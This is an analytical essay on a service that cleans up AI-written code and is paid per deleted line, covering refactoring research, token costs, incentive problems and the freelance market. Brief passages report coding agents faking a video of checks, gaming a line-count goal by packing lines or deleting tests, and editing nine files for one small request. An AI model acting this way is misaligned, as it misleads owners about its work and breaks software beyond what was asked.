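Generated tests can still help make products very reliable. Luu describes working at Centaur, a chip company where about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company didn't review code by default, yet it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu has since found that the method works for software too. Slopfix's three engineers can't match that effort in a week, but they could use generated tests on the functions where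 a mistake would do the most harm.

A machine-checked proof can cover every input. A program called a solver turns both versions into logical formulas and searches for an input on which they disagree. For the delivery charge, it would look for:

a total where (total ≥ 50) and (total > 50) give different answers

The only solution is $50, so the solver would find the order that the tests missed. If the engineers restored the separate rule for phone orders, the solver would find no solution, which would prove that the two versions agree for every possible total.

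However, the proof holds only for what the formulas describe. Proving that a whole web application still behaves the same way would also require formulas describing its database, the browser and any outside services. Proof is therefore most practical for self-contained calculations such as prices, taxes and access rights. Most of the refactoring experiments above used tests instead, and some research used weaker checks. *REFINE* (2026), which tried its system on 450 Java files, checked the output without running the code and acknowledges that this does not fully validate behaviour.

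Even a proof that the outputs match wouldn't show that the new code is as fast as the old. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents try to speed up code, success at preserving behaviour was almost uncorrelated with success at making the code faster (0.042). A merged function that handles every case might be slower than the specialised copies it replaced, and the difference wouldn't appear in an inventory of screens and endpoints unless somebody timed them.

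### Engineers choose, agents carry out

Slopfix would reply to much of this that its engineers choose the changes and its agents only carry them out. *CodeTaste* is the best support for this arrangement, since GPT-5.2 scored nearly nine times as high with a detailed description as with a focus area alone. Horikawa and colleagues similarly recommend that developers identify the parts of a system that need restructuring and agents do the mechanical work.

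But a language model wrote the descriptions in *CodeTaste* from the developers' finished changes, after people who knew the project had already made the difficult decisions. Slopfix's engineers must make those decisions themselves, within a week, about code they have never seen.

The team also says that its agents find the redundant code, which leaves the engineers to approve or reject their proposals. The nearest equivalent in *CodeTaste* had the agent write several plans and a judge pick one. Agents scored only 20.6% this way, even though the judge had read the full description of the real refactoring. An engineer can do better than that judge by rejecting every plan and writing another, but this takes time the agents were meant to save.

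Choosing well doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying out the change, either. When a test fails, the team loses some time and the agent tries again. A hidden change like the $50 order is worse, because it reaches the client and may not surface until after the two-week warranty has ended. None of these studies measured how often engineers catch such changes when they review an agent's refactoring, which would be the most useful evidence about Slopfix's method.

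Programmers who use agents for this work report very different experiences. Akbik asked an agent for one small change to a month-old project, and it edited nine files and broke the login screen while fixing a button. Others are delighted that agents have let them clean up code they had neglected for years. One programmer gave each of about 50 source files to a separate agent, reviewed the combined list of problems, and had the agents make 70 small fixes, which took about half an hour of personal effort. Saplin's media player lost almost a third of its lines of code and still passed all its tests.

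How people supervised the agents may explain much of the difference. Saplin's project had tests from early on, and the programmer with 50 files checked the list before anything changed, whereas Akbik admits to no longer knowing what was in the app. But people who are pleased with a cleanup usually judge it by their tests and by using the program, so they may have missed changes in behaviour that neither has exposed yet.

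## What cleaner code is worth to its owner

Even a cleanup that breaks nothing is worth buying only if it brings the owner more than $10,000 in benefits. The tidier code might let agents do later work more cheaply, or let people do it faster.

### The same program, clean and messy

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), Trivedi and Schmitt gave an agent the same tasks in clean and messy versions of the same programs. They measured cleanliness by counting violations of the long list of rules that SonarQube, a code-scanning tool, checks. Both researchers work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, so their employer would gain from a finding that code with fewer violations saves money.

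AI agents created six pairs of codebases, each a cleaner and a messier version of the same program. For three of the pairs, agents degraded one of SonarSource's own clean codebases into something a team without code review might have written, with copied logic, dead code and fewer small helper functions. For the other three, agents took a public project and fixed violations from SonarQube's list. The agents reran the tests as they went, so the two versions of each program should behave alike, at least in what the tests cover.

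| Repository | What agents did | Non-comment lines, clean | Non-comment lines, messy | Violations, clean | Violations, messy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| sonar-sca | Degraded it | 128,800 | 136,700 | 94 | 2,825 |
| sonar-caas-poc | Degraded it | 26,200 | 31,500 | 16 | 855 |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | Degraded it | 45,600 | 38,400 | 199 | 1,319 |
| commons-bcel | Cleaned it | 55,100 | 54,800 | 694 | 2,711 |
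| genie | Cleaned it | 118,800 | 116,700 | 152 | 1,262 |
| ckan | Cleaned it | 133,400 | 132,100 | 1,006 | 3,632 |

The 33 tasks described the desired behaviour without naming any file or function, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. One task was to make a job-launching system record the stage at which a launch failed. Most tasks involved the parts of the code where the two versions differed most, but six were controls involving parts that were identical. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

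The agents passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. On clean code they used 7.1% fewer input tokens (the text a model reads) and 8.5% fewer output tokens (the text it writes). They also returned 34% less often to files they had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as a sign that the agents were surer of their edits.

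The token saving is a rough estimate. Of the 27 tasks that weren't controls, 16 took fewer input tokens on clean code and 11 took more, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time. Among ten identical attempts, the one that used the most tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. On the control tasks, where there should have been no difference, agents used 3.8% more input tokens on clean code. Most of the saving came from tasks that crossed several modules. The drop in revisits is more convincing, because it appeared in all six repositories.

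### Clean code isn't necessarily shorter

Slopfix sells shorter code, but the clean and messy versions in this study are almost the same length. The six clean versions total about 507,900 lines and the six messy ones 510,200. In all three repositories that agents cleaned, the clean version was slightly longer, partly because the agents split some huge functions into helpers. A team paid per deleted line would have earned nothing for that work. The study therefore measures the value of cleaner code, and its 7% to 8% saving can't be treated as the saving from a smaller codebase.

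The clean version of sonarcloud-codedatalake was 19% longer than the messy one, but agents used 29% fewer input tokens on it. Its logic was much simpler, with a complexity score of 34 per thousand lines against 216.5 for the messy version. In commons-bcel, the cleaning agents replaced two very large branching functions with short ones that each call about ten named helpers. The files were no shorter, but on one task agents could search for the helper they needed and used 35% fewer input tokens.

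Length did seem to matter in sonar-caas-poc once the researchers had evened out the comments. The clean version originally had 5,300 fewer lines of code but 8,205 more lines of comments, and agents saved no input tokens on it. With the comments evened out and five trials of each task, agents used 18% fewer input tokens on the clean version, or 13% fewer after the researchers adjusted for the length of the files that the agents read. This suggests that shorter files accounted for roughly five percentage points of the saving, and that wordy comments can increase an owner's token use, though Slopfix's line count excludes them.

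### Does size matter by itself?

Other evidence points to the length of individual files. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had three language models review and fix 465 pull requests written by agents. They compared the number of tokens used with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that CodeScene's software gives each file. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. A typical healthy pull request scored 6.9 points above a typical unhealthy one, which corresponds to 22% to 35% fewer tokens.

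When the researchers controlled for file length, the link with CodeHealth disappeared. They infer that unhealthy code costs more largely because its files are long. The comparison can't prove cause, and one of the researchers works at CodeScene. According to their summary, the earlier experiment *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that less healthy Java and C++ files needed more input tokens even after controlling for length, but that the link largely disappeared in Python.

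If long files are the problem, an owner could get much of the benefit by splitting a 3,000-line file without deleting anything. Deleting an unused module that agents never open would shorten the codebase but wouldn't make their work cheaper. A small experiment in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) fits this view. Claude Code and Codex had to move an application to a new version of a library. Together they succeeded in 4 of 6 runs on a lean repository and 5 of 6 when it also contained irrelevant documents, but in only 3 of 12 when the irrelevant material was code inside files they had to edit. The researchers consider the runs too few to show more than a direction.

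There is less evidence about the effect of a codebase's total size. Software Improvement Group says that AI raises productivity by about 60% in codebases of 10,000 lines and that the gain collapses by the time they reach 100,000 lines, citing a large Stanford analysis. But in AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), the Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch calls the curve relating productivity gains to codebase size illustrative and "less empirically proven" than the rest of the talk.

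Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests pointed out existing code that the pull request didn't touch. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. On that estimate, a repository with 65% fewer files would have odds about 13% lower, reducing the share to about 5.7%. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern. Farrag compared different repositories, so something other than size may explain the difference. By Farrag's account, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) also found large differences in how smoothly repositories handled pull requests, even after adjusting for size and age.

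### Recovering the fee in tokens

Trivedi and Schmitt put the average coding task on a standard benchmark at around 4 million tokens, a figure they draw partly from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). That paper also found that input tokens account for most of the cost. Suppose a cleanup saves 7.5% of the tokens, and the owner's agent runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the full input price of $2 per million tokens in Anthropic's *Pricing*:

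4,000,000 tokens × 7.5% = 300,000 tokens saved per task

300,000 tokens × $2 per million = $0.60 saved per task

$10,000 ÷ $0.60 = about 16,700 tasks

An owner who gave the agent ten tasks every working day would take nearly seven years to recover the fee. A more expensive model would shorten that time, but discounts for repeated text would lengthen it. An agent resends the conversation at every step, and Anthropic charges far less for cached text, which it has recently processed and stored.

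| Model | Tasks to recover $10,000 at the full input price | Tasks if every saved token was cached |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16,700 | 167,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8,300 | 167,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3,300 | 133,000 |

The real number should lie between the two columns, because agents also read some text for the first time and write some themselves. A much larger saving wouldn't change the conclusion. If token use fell by 65%, in line with the cut in Slopfix's example, the owner would still need about 1,900 tasks at Sonnet's full price.

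Calculating from actual spending gives a similar answer. Software Improvement Group quotes Anthropic's estimate that enterprise customers spend roughly $150 to $250 per developer per month. At $200, a 7.5% reduction saves $180 per developer per year, so a company would need about 56 developers working in the cleaned codebase to recover the fee within a year.

Owners also have cheaper ways to cut the bill. Mohammadi and colleagues ran the same tasks with six combinations of model and agent software. Every run passed every test, but some combinations used up to 12.8 times as many input tokens as others. Caching makes the difference in dollars harder to compare, but it's much larger than 7.5%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing a task more carefully can also save a substantial number of tokens on some tasks. If tokens are the only concern, switching models or agent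 software and writing more careful task descriptions are both worth trying before a $10,000 cleanup.

### Adding developer time

Developers' time is worth much more than the tokens saved. Software Improvement Group values a developer at €150,000 a year, or about €1.40 a minute over 220 eight-hour days. Saving one minute of that time per task would be worth more than twice the 60 cents saved in tokens.

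The company also estimates that raising a system's maintainability from two stars to four frees 5.8 full-time developers from the work of keeping it running, which saves about €870,000 a year. Going from three stars to four frees only 0.8 developers, or €120,000, so most of the gain comes from moving from two stars to three.

On the larger figure, the savings would cover Slopfix's fee in less than a week. But cleaning up a system can free 5.8 developers only if at least that many maintain it, and a vibe-coded application may have one owner and no developers. Slopfix promises fewer lines of code, not a higher star rating, and nobody has measured how much a week of deletion raises that rating. Software Improvement Group also has a commercial reason to estimate a high cost for neglected code.

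A smaller calculation suits Slopfix's market better. At €150,000 a year, a developer costs about €680 a day. If we treat a euro as a dollar, the cleanup has to save about 15 days of work to cover the fee. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite research by Besker and others in which developers wasted 23% of their time on technical debt, or about 50 days a year. For a lone developer, the cleanup would have to remove almost a third of that waste to pay for itself in the first year. For a team of five, the figure is about 6%, which seems achievable in a badly bloated codebase.

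A cleanup is worth less once owners account for the time they spend checking the application afterwards and dealing with anything that broke. The guardrails also need upkeep. Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents with a correct coding standard, no standard or an outdated one. In the last two cases, the existing code showed the better practice. Agents followed the better practice every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with none, and never with an outdated one. An owner who doesn't maintain the CLAUDE.md file may eventually be better off deleting it.

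Paying for cleaner code looks less worthwhile for an owner who never reads it. Such an owner loses no time to confusing functions, and Trivedi and Schmitt's agents succeeded just as often on messy code. The remaining benefit is mainly avoiding faults caused by duplication. As Ma and colleagues point out, somebody has to fix a bug in every copy, and copies that should behave alike can start to behave differently without anyone noticing.

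### Rewriting from scratch

Agents write code so quickly that an owner might do better to rewrite the software from scratch. The behaviour inventory could serve as the specification, so nobody would have to work out what the old code was for. At Sonnet's full input price, a 4-million-token task costs $8, so Slopfix's fee would pay for 1,250 such tasks.

Willison (2026), in *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*, replies that such rewrites rarely work. The old system keeps changing while the team builds its replacement, and the team gradually discovers that nobody fully understands what the old one does. The company often ends up running both. Willison recommends adding as many automated tests as possible and then making targeted refactors, which is close to what a careful cleanup service would do. The projects he describes take months or years. An agent that finishes in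 a week leaves less time for the old system to change, but the agent still needs an accurate account of what that system does.

How well AI agents can rewrite a project depends heavily on its size. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) had agents translate whole repositories and tested whether the results behaved like the originals. The average pass rate was 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines, but most projects above 100,000 lines averaged below 20%. The agents used models from around the start of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so current models should do better. Rewriting is a serious alternative for the many vibe-coded projects under 10,000 lines, but it is much riskier for the 100,000-line project in Slopfix's example.

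Writing a new application with agents may also cost more than the price of a single task suggests. Software Improvement Group estimates that the agents behind the FastRender browser engine used €10 million to €15 million of tokens, or about €3 to €5 per line. At that rate, a new 35,000-line application would cost more than €100,000, although most web applications are far easier to write than a browser.

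### Waiting for better models

An owner can also leave the code alone and let future agents deal with it. Reading surplus code is getting cheaper. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and Opus 5.5 at $4. Some newer models also write less verbose code, so next year's agent might do the cleanup for little more than the cost of its tokens. Work can continue in the meantime. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) discusses an essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, who observes that teams with agents keep making progress in codebases that people no longer understand. Ronacher doesn't claim that this is good or that it will last.

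Lemmer-Webber objects that producing code was never the slow part of programming. Understanding and reviewing it take longer and matter more, and people who let agents write code faster than they can read it end up taking it on faith. Lemmer-Webber cites an experiment in which researchers hid three bugs in about 100 lines of voting-machine software. Expert reviewers knew there were bugs and spent about 20 hours between them searching, but none found the hardest one. If later review is that unreliable, an owner has good reason to keep the code understandable from the start. The experiment also raises doubts about Slopfix's work, since its engineers have to get through thousands of lines a day.

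Delaying a cleanup makes most sense for an application that rarely changes, because bloat does little harm until somebody has to work on the code. Even Software Improvement Group accepts that a stable system near the end of its life can carry technical debt that would be unacceptable in one under active development. Delay is riskier when agents add features every week, because each new feature can bring more duplicate code. Slopfix would still charge at most $10,000 for a week next year, but a week's work might remove a smaller share of the excess code.

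### Treating the code as disposable

Some people go further and regard the code as temporary. They argue that if an agent can regenerate a feature whenever it needs to change, nobody has to maintain the old version, and its bloat is discarded along with it.

*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that old code has a value that new code lacks, even if AI wrote both, because people have tested, corrected and relied on the old code in daily use. Somebody must check a regenerated version all over again. Users may also depend on details that no specification mentions. For example, a new version could change the order of items in an exported file and break another program that reads it.

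This reply is strong for an online shop but weak for a prototype or a tool for a single event, which may never need another change. Cleaning up such applications would also be a waste. If a lone developer plans to retire an application in six months, a cleanup would have to save more than half of the time they would otherwise lose to technical debt in that period to cover the fee.

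## What paying by the deleted line rewards

Whether a cleanup repays its cost also depends on what the engineers do to earn the money. In Slopfix's example, the team earns about 15 cents for each non-comment line it removes until it reaches the 65,000-line target, and nothing after that. Removing 45,500 lines would earn $7,000. If three engineers work 40 hours each, the full $10,000 fee comes to about $83 an hour per engineer, and the $7,000 to about $58. That has to cover their coding agents and the free analyses that lead to no work. If the team spends a total of 20 hours on such analyses for every job it wins, the $83 falls to about $71. TechRadar considers $10,000 affordable for a week's work by three seasoned developers, and on these figures the team isn't overcharging.

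The proportional rule is safer than paying only for complete success. Under an all-or-nothing fee, a team that had removed 64,000 lines would get $10,000 if it removed 1,000 more and nothing if it didn't, so it might delete something it shouldn't. Slopfix's rule pays $154 for those 1,000 lines.

Paying by the deleted line pays engineers as much for removing a line that stops a shop from charging a customer twice as for removing a line of dead code, and it pays nothing for checking. If the engineers are short of time, spending an hour working out what an old check is for and then keeping it costs them $83 in lost pay. Economists call this a multitask problem. When pay depends on the part of a job that is easy to count, people tend to put less effort into the rest. Slopfix's engineers may well do careful work anyway, since a new business needs satisfied clients, but a client can't tell in advance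 whether they will.

### Choosing the target

Suppose the engineers' analysis shows that they could safely remove 65,000 lines, and they propose a target of 40,000. At 25 cents a line, they would earn the full $10,000 and have no financial reason to remove the other 25,000. The free analysis does little to prevent this because Slopfix carries it out, so the team that knows how much could go also gains from a modest target. The ban on code golf, the behaviour inventory and the warranty concern how the team removes lines, so they don't help either. The best protection may be Slopfix's advertising, since a team that promotes cuts of up to 65% will find it awkward to propose a much smaller one.

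A client can also lose by setting the target too high. Raising it from 65,000 lines to 80,000 lowers the price per line to 12.5 cents. The team would then earn only $8,125 for the 65,000 lines it can remove safely, and would have to delete code it had meant to leave alone to earn the other $1,875. A modest target gives the engineers time to test, so a client who cares more about a working application than a small one might reasonably prefer it.

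### Cheap ways to lower the count

Saplin, who gave an agent the goal of reducing the line count, lists shortcuts an agent can take: packing lines together, reformatting, moving code where it isn't counted, and, if the instructions are careless, deleting tests. An engineer should recognise most of these, but some are harder to tell apart from good work.

Replacing hand-written code with a library is often sensible. In the invented breakdown of Slopfix's example, libraries replaced 15,000 lines, which would earn about $2,300. Suppose 4,000 of those lines draw charts, and the engineers replace them with 300 lines that call a 30,000-line charting library. This cuts the count by 3,700 lines and adds $569 to the fee, but the application now depends on about 26,000 more lines. Having somebody else maintain the library is a benefit, but the web developer Christian Heilmann warns that solutions advertised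 as taking "only" a few lines tend to have many dependencies.

The code-golf ban doesn't cover such replacements, but the free analysis could identify them in advance if the team shares that much detail. The inventory would show whether the charts still appear, and the warranty would cover a chart that broke in the first fortnight, but neither would help if the library's maintainers abandoned it a year later. Moving the client's own code into a separate package would be worse, because the client would still have to maintain every line after paying for its removal.

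Terse code presents a different problem, as this small example shows:

```
Before
  if (total >= 50) {
    charge = 0
  } else {
    charge = 5
  }

After
  charge = total >= 50 ? 0 : 5
```

In the shorter version, the question mark introduces the value to use if the condition holds, and the colon introduces the alternative. Many programmers would prefer this version, and removing the four lines earns the team 62 cents. Nesting several such conditions on one line would remove more lines but make the code much harder to follow. Heilmann compares terse code to text without vowels, which people can read but tires them faster than a proper sentence.

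Slopfix's ban on code golf should prevent the extreme cases, but it leaves the borderline ones to the engineers' judgement. The line count also depends on the formatter, a tool that breaks long lines at a set width. If the engineers widened the limit from 80 characters to 120 and 5,000 line breaks disappeared, they would earn $769 without changing any logic. An analysis made beforehand wouldn't catch this, nor would the inventory or the warranty, because the application would behave as before.

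Removing 5,000 lines of error handling would earn the same $769 and put the client at more risk. The free analysis might estimate how many such lines there are without establishing what each one is for. The code-golf ban doesn't apply here either, and the inventory is weakest on the rare cases that error handling covers.

The warranty would catch a fault that surfaces within days, but rarer faults mostly escape it. Suppose the deleted code included 20 checks that mattered, and that the application needs each of them about once a year:

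expected failures in two weeks = 20 × 14 ÷ 365 = 0.77

The client should expect fewer than one failure during the warranty and about 19 over the rest of the year.

Paying by the deleted line can discourage testing. If tests count as code and the fee depends on the net reduction, a team still short of its target earns about 15 cents for every line of tests it deletes and loses the same amount for every line it adds. Adding 3,000 lines of characterization tests, probably the best protection the client could have, would cost the team $462. Neither Tom's Hardware nor TechRadar reports whether Slopfix counts tests.

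### Lines produced and lines spent

Slopfix reverses the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines they write. *History of software metrics as a subject area* traces that practice to the late 1960s, when lines per programmer-month were routinely used to measure productivity and defects per thousand lines to measure quality.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was an early critic of measuring productivity by lines of code per day. In *Programming methodologies, their objectives and their nature*, an essay from the mid-1970s, he argued that a programmer's job is to produce solutions, and that unnecessary lines make a solution poorer. In his view, the measure was meaningless, and it was also harmful because it encouraged "the fast production of insipid code".

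Dijkstra's best-known remark on counting lines of code is in his 1988 essay *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. He wrote that anyone who counts lines should regard them as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced", and that the usual practice put them on the wrong side of the ledger. The idea seems to have come from somebody else. *Two views of programming*, an essay he wrote in the 1970s, describes a lecture in which a respected computer scientist measured productivity by lines produced. An audience member proposed "lines of code used" instead and made the point about the ledger. The speaker kept the original measure because he had no other that could be properly quantified. Slopfix's rule has much the same attraction, since both sides can check a line count and few other qualities of code are as easy to put in an invoice.

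*Understanding Software Productivity*, an older examination of large systems, says it is reasonable to assume that 10,000 lines cost $100,000 to $250,000 to develop. At those rates, if lines were an asset worth their development cost, removing 65,000 of them would destroy at least $650,000 of the client's property.

Companies have also based payments to each other on line counts. In the 1980s, Microsoft wrote much of the OS/2 operating system for IBM, and IBM wanted pay to depend on K-LOCs, or thousands of lines of code. In PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer recalls asking whether Microsoft should make less money if a developer with a good idea did in 4,000 lines what would otherwise take 20,000. With strictly proportional pay, the shorter version would have earned Microsoft four fifths less.

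According to *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010), Apple managers began asking programmers in 1982 to submit a weekly form reporting how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, Apple's graphics library, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered "-2000". A few weeks later, the managers stopped asking him for the form.

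At Slopfix's rate, Atkinson would have earned $308 for the lines he deleted and nothing for the sixfold increase in speed. According to the fuller account in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012), he had found a simpler, more general algorithm, and the shorter code was a by-product. The story is a good argument against rewarding long programs but a weaker one for rewarding short ones, because Atkinson wasn't trying to reduce the number of lines.

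A bonus for deleted lines would also be easy to abuse inside a company, where programmers could add unnecessary code and later collect the bonus for deleting it. Slopfix largely avoids this problem because other people wrote the code before its engineers arrived.

### What size can predict

People still use line counts despite these objections, partly because they predict problems in code fairly well. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reviews research in which size was the only code measure that could estimate maintenance to some extent. *The Repeat Offenders* (2025), which tries to predict which methods will have the most bugs, describes size as one of the most important measures. Like Slopfix, it leaves out comments and blank lines. In *Does class size matter?* (2021), the number of lines correlated significantly with the number of defects. *Unveiling Hybrid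 Cyclomatic Complexity* (2025) cites a study in which a system's size correlated with testing effort more strongly than any other measure did.

More elaborate measures often turn out to be measuring size indirectly. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes research by El Emam and colleagues, who found that most of a standard set of measures for object-oriented code lost their link with faults after they controlled for size. One way to control for size is a partial correlation, which estimates how two things are related once a third has been taken out:

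partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between complexity and defects, r₂ the correlation between complexity and size, and r₃ the correlation between defects and size. If they are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.02 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.04. In this invented case, complexity looked like a useful predictor of defects only because complex code tends to be long.

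*Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021) cites work by Shihab in which both complexity and combinations of measures tracked the effort of correcting defects better than code size did.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that deleting lines improves a program. A long module may have more defects because it does more, and a cleanup isn't supposed to change what the program does. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) raises a related difficulty with coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on one another. More coupling usually takes more lines, so it makes little sense to ask what happens to defects when coupling rises and size stays fixed. Slopfix's clients need to know what happens when someone shortens a program without changing what it does, and comparing different modules doesn't measure that.

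The old measure of quality, bugs per thousand lines, can make a good cleanup look bad. A 100,000-line application with 200 bugs has 2 per thousand lines. If the team deletes 14,000 lines of dead code that contains none of the bugs, the figure rises to 2.3, though the application's users are no worse off.

Shorter code could still save a lot of reading. In *On Understanding Programs*, Dijkstra wanted the effort of understanding a program to grow no faster than its length, and thought programmers should admit defeat if they could do no better than growth with the square of the length. A 65% cut would save 65% of the effort if effort is proportional to length, and about 88% if it grows with the square, since 0.35² is about 0.12. Both figures assume that the remaining lines are as easy to read as the old ones, which a line count doesn't measure.

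### Paying for something else

If Slopfix billed hourly at $83, its engineers would earn as much for testing as for deleting code. They would gain nothing by removing a doubtful check, but also nothing by working quickly. A client whose codebase shrank by 45,500 lines would pay $10,000 for the week instead of $7,000, and a client whose codebase barely shrank would also pay $10,000. Slopfix's rule protects clients from paying for an unproductive week, which is valuable to those who can't judge the work themselves.

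Paying for a better quality score sounds safer than paying for deleted lines, but it depends on the score. *The Repeat Offenders* gives the formula for one long-established example, the Maintainability Index:

index = 171 − 5.2 × ln(Halstead volume) − 0.23 × cyclomatic complexity − 16.2 × ln(lines)

Halstead volume measures how much information a reader must process, based on the symbols in the code. If an engineer folds a ten-line function into one line without changing its symbols or branches, its Halstead volume stays the same, but the maintainability index rises by 16.2 × ln 10, or about 37 points. A client who paid by this index would reward engineers for putting the same code on fewer lines.

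CodeScene's CodeHealth score relies on more than 25 code smells and is harder to raise by joining lines. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), a proposal for setting maintainability targets, cites evidence from 39 proprietary projects linking the score to defect density and to the time developers needed to make changes. But this score can distort the work too. In Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment, agents that worked to improve CodeHealth also produced many more functions with too many parameters.

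Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, lists lines of code among three bad measures and recommends two others. One is function points, which measure how much a program does for its users. A cleanup should leave the function point count unchanged, so the count can't set the fee, but a drop would be a warning that functionality had been lost. The other is defect removal efficiency, the share of bugs that a team finds before release. If Slopfix's engineers caught 18 regressions during the week and the client found two more afterwards, their efficiency would be 90%. A prospective client could judge safety better from published efficiency figures for several jobs than from another line count.

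The time needed to make a later change is closest to what most owners want to buy. A client could write ten realistic requests, keep them secret until delivery, and have an agent attempt each one ten times on the old code and ten times on the new. At the $8 per task estimated earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, those 200 runs would cost about $1,600. But identical attempts vary so much that ten tasks would probably reveal only a large improvement. Testing human developers is harder, because anyone who has made a change once will make it faster the second time. A client could base a bonus on such a trial, but the results are too noisy to determine the whole fee.

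### Terms that would close the gaps

Most of these problems have remedies that keep the line count as the basis for payment. Before work starts, a client could ask for the following:

- The engineers break the proposed target down into dead code, clones, library replacements and so on, with examples. This would make an easy target harder to hide and let the client seek a second opinion.
- Both sides name the counting tool, the files it reads and the exact version of the code they start from, and run one formatter with the same settings on the code before and after.
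- Tests, generated files and guardrails stay out of the count. Code that the team moves to another repository or package counts as still present, and the client approves every new library.
- Error handling and input checks earn nothing. The engineers may still remove them but must list each removal with a reason.
- The engineers regularly sort their deletions into structural improvements and cheap ones, as Saplin's instructions require of an agent, and stop when only cheap ones remain.
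- The client, or somebody the client hires, runs the behaviour inventory on the finished application. After Luu's experience with a faked video from a coding agent, a recording of the checks wouldn't be enough.

The choice of which files to count can affect the payment as much as the work does. Saplin's media player shrank by 31.7% when the count included device-specific code, but by 37.4% when it covered only the main programming language. Under Slopfix's rule, with a 40% reduction target, the payment for the same weekend of deletions would be about $7,920 by the first count and $9,360 by the second.

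The client could also split the fee, paying $4,000 for the inventory and a set of tests and up to $6,000 for deleted lines. Each line would then be worth about 9 cents instead of 15, so the engineers would have less reason to rush the checking. The client would owe the $4,000 even if the cleanup failed, but would keep the inventory and the tests.

For faults that take longer to appear, the client could hold back $3,000 for 90 days and deduct $500 for each regression. Deducting only the payment for restored lines would be a weak penalty, since restoring a 40-line check would cost the team $6. With the 20 rarely needed checks from the earlier example, the expected deduction would be about $380 over two weeks and $2,470 over 90 days. The two-week figure is less than the $769 that deleting the error handling could earn if the contract still paid for it. A 90-day period would normally include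 three monthly invoicing runs, although a year-end report could fall outside it.

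## Who pays for AI code cleanup, and how much

Clients who don't want to negotiate such terms can hire one of the freelancers or small firms that also repair AI-written software. Most charge far less than Slopfix, and such services existed at least ten months before it launched.

### The first sellers

The trade attracted attention partly as a joke. In September 2025, 404 Media followed up a screenshot popular on LinkedIn that showed people calling themselves "vibe coding cleanup specialists". The reporter couldn't confirm that any of them earned money from it, but did find others who were doing the work. One was Hamid Siddiqi, who sells repairs on the freelance site Fiverr. According to the excerpts on Slashdot, he had 15 to 20 regular clients as well as one-off projects. He listed faults such as inconsistent screens, slow code, and features that worked but felt clunky, and fixing these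 wouldn't necessarily make a codebase shorter.

Another interviewee, Swatantra Sohni, had started VibeCodeFixers.com to match troubled projects with experienced developers. Almost 300 developers had signed up, but the site had matched only 30 to 40 projects. Sohni said he hadn't yet promoted the service and was concentrating on recruiting developers, so these figures are a poor guide to demand. He said the people with projects were mostly product managers, salespeople and small business owners. Many had run up large AI bills on the last 10% to 20% of an app, where each new feature broke an old one.

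Software companies were also advertising cleanup services. Ulam Labs' *How to Know When Your Vibe-Coded App Needs Cleaning?* (2025) promotes the firm's service with a list of warning signs, starting with duplicated code. It gives no price. It also advises owners to tidy each file when they have to change it anyway, which costs much less than hiring anyone.

Few sellers disclose what they earn. Bhushan, in *How QuickLaunch made $120k+ fixing vibe-coded apps in 2025*, claims revenue equal to twelve Slopfix jobs at full price. The post advertises Bhushan's services, and nobody else has confirmed the figure. It also warns, without evidence, that a $1,000 fix today becomes a $30,000 crisis in six months. But the details of the work are believable. Bhushan describes one application with the same server request written five different ways, and another with three date formatters, none of which handled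 every time zone correctly.

### What the marketplaces counted

Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarises the most widely quoted evidence of growth, a Guardian report from September 2026. Freelancer.com told the newspaper that listings for correcting AI-generated work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. If the comparison is between periods of equal length, the earlier total was about 5,750.

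The growth rate covers listings for several kinds of work, and the summary has no separate figure for code. The most common category was graphic design, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Freelancer.com found the listings by searching for phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". This search could include listings from a company that wants its chatbot to make fewer mistakes, and it would miss a listing from a founder who writes only that the login page is broken.

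Two other marketplaces gave the Guardian figures that are even harder to apply to code. Upwork reported 70% more jobs fixing AI output than a year earlier, again for all kinds of work. Fiverr reported that searches for "AI cleanup" services had grown more than twentyfold since 2023. That figure measures searches rather than purchases, and the number of searches could still be small because few people had reason to use that phrase in 2023.

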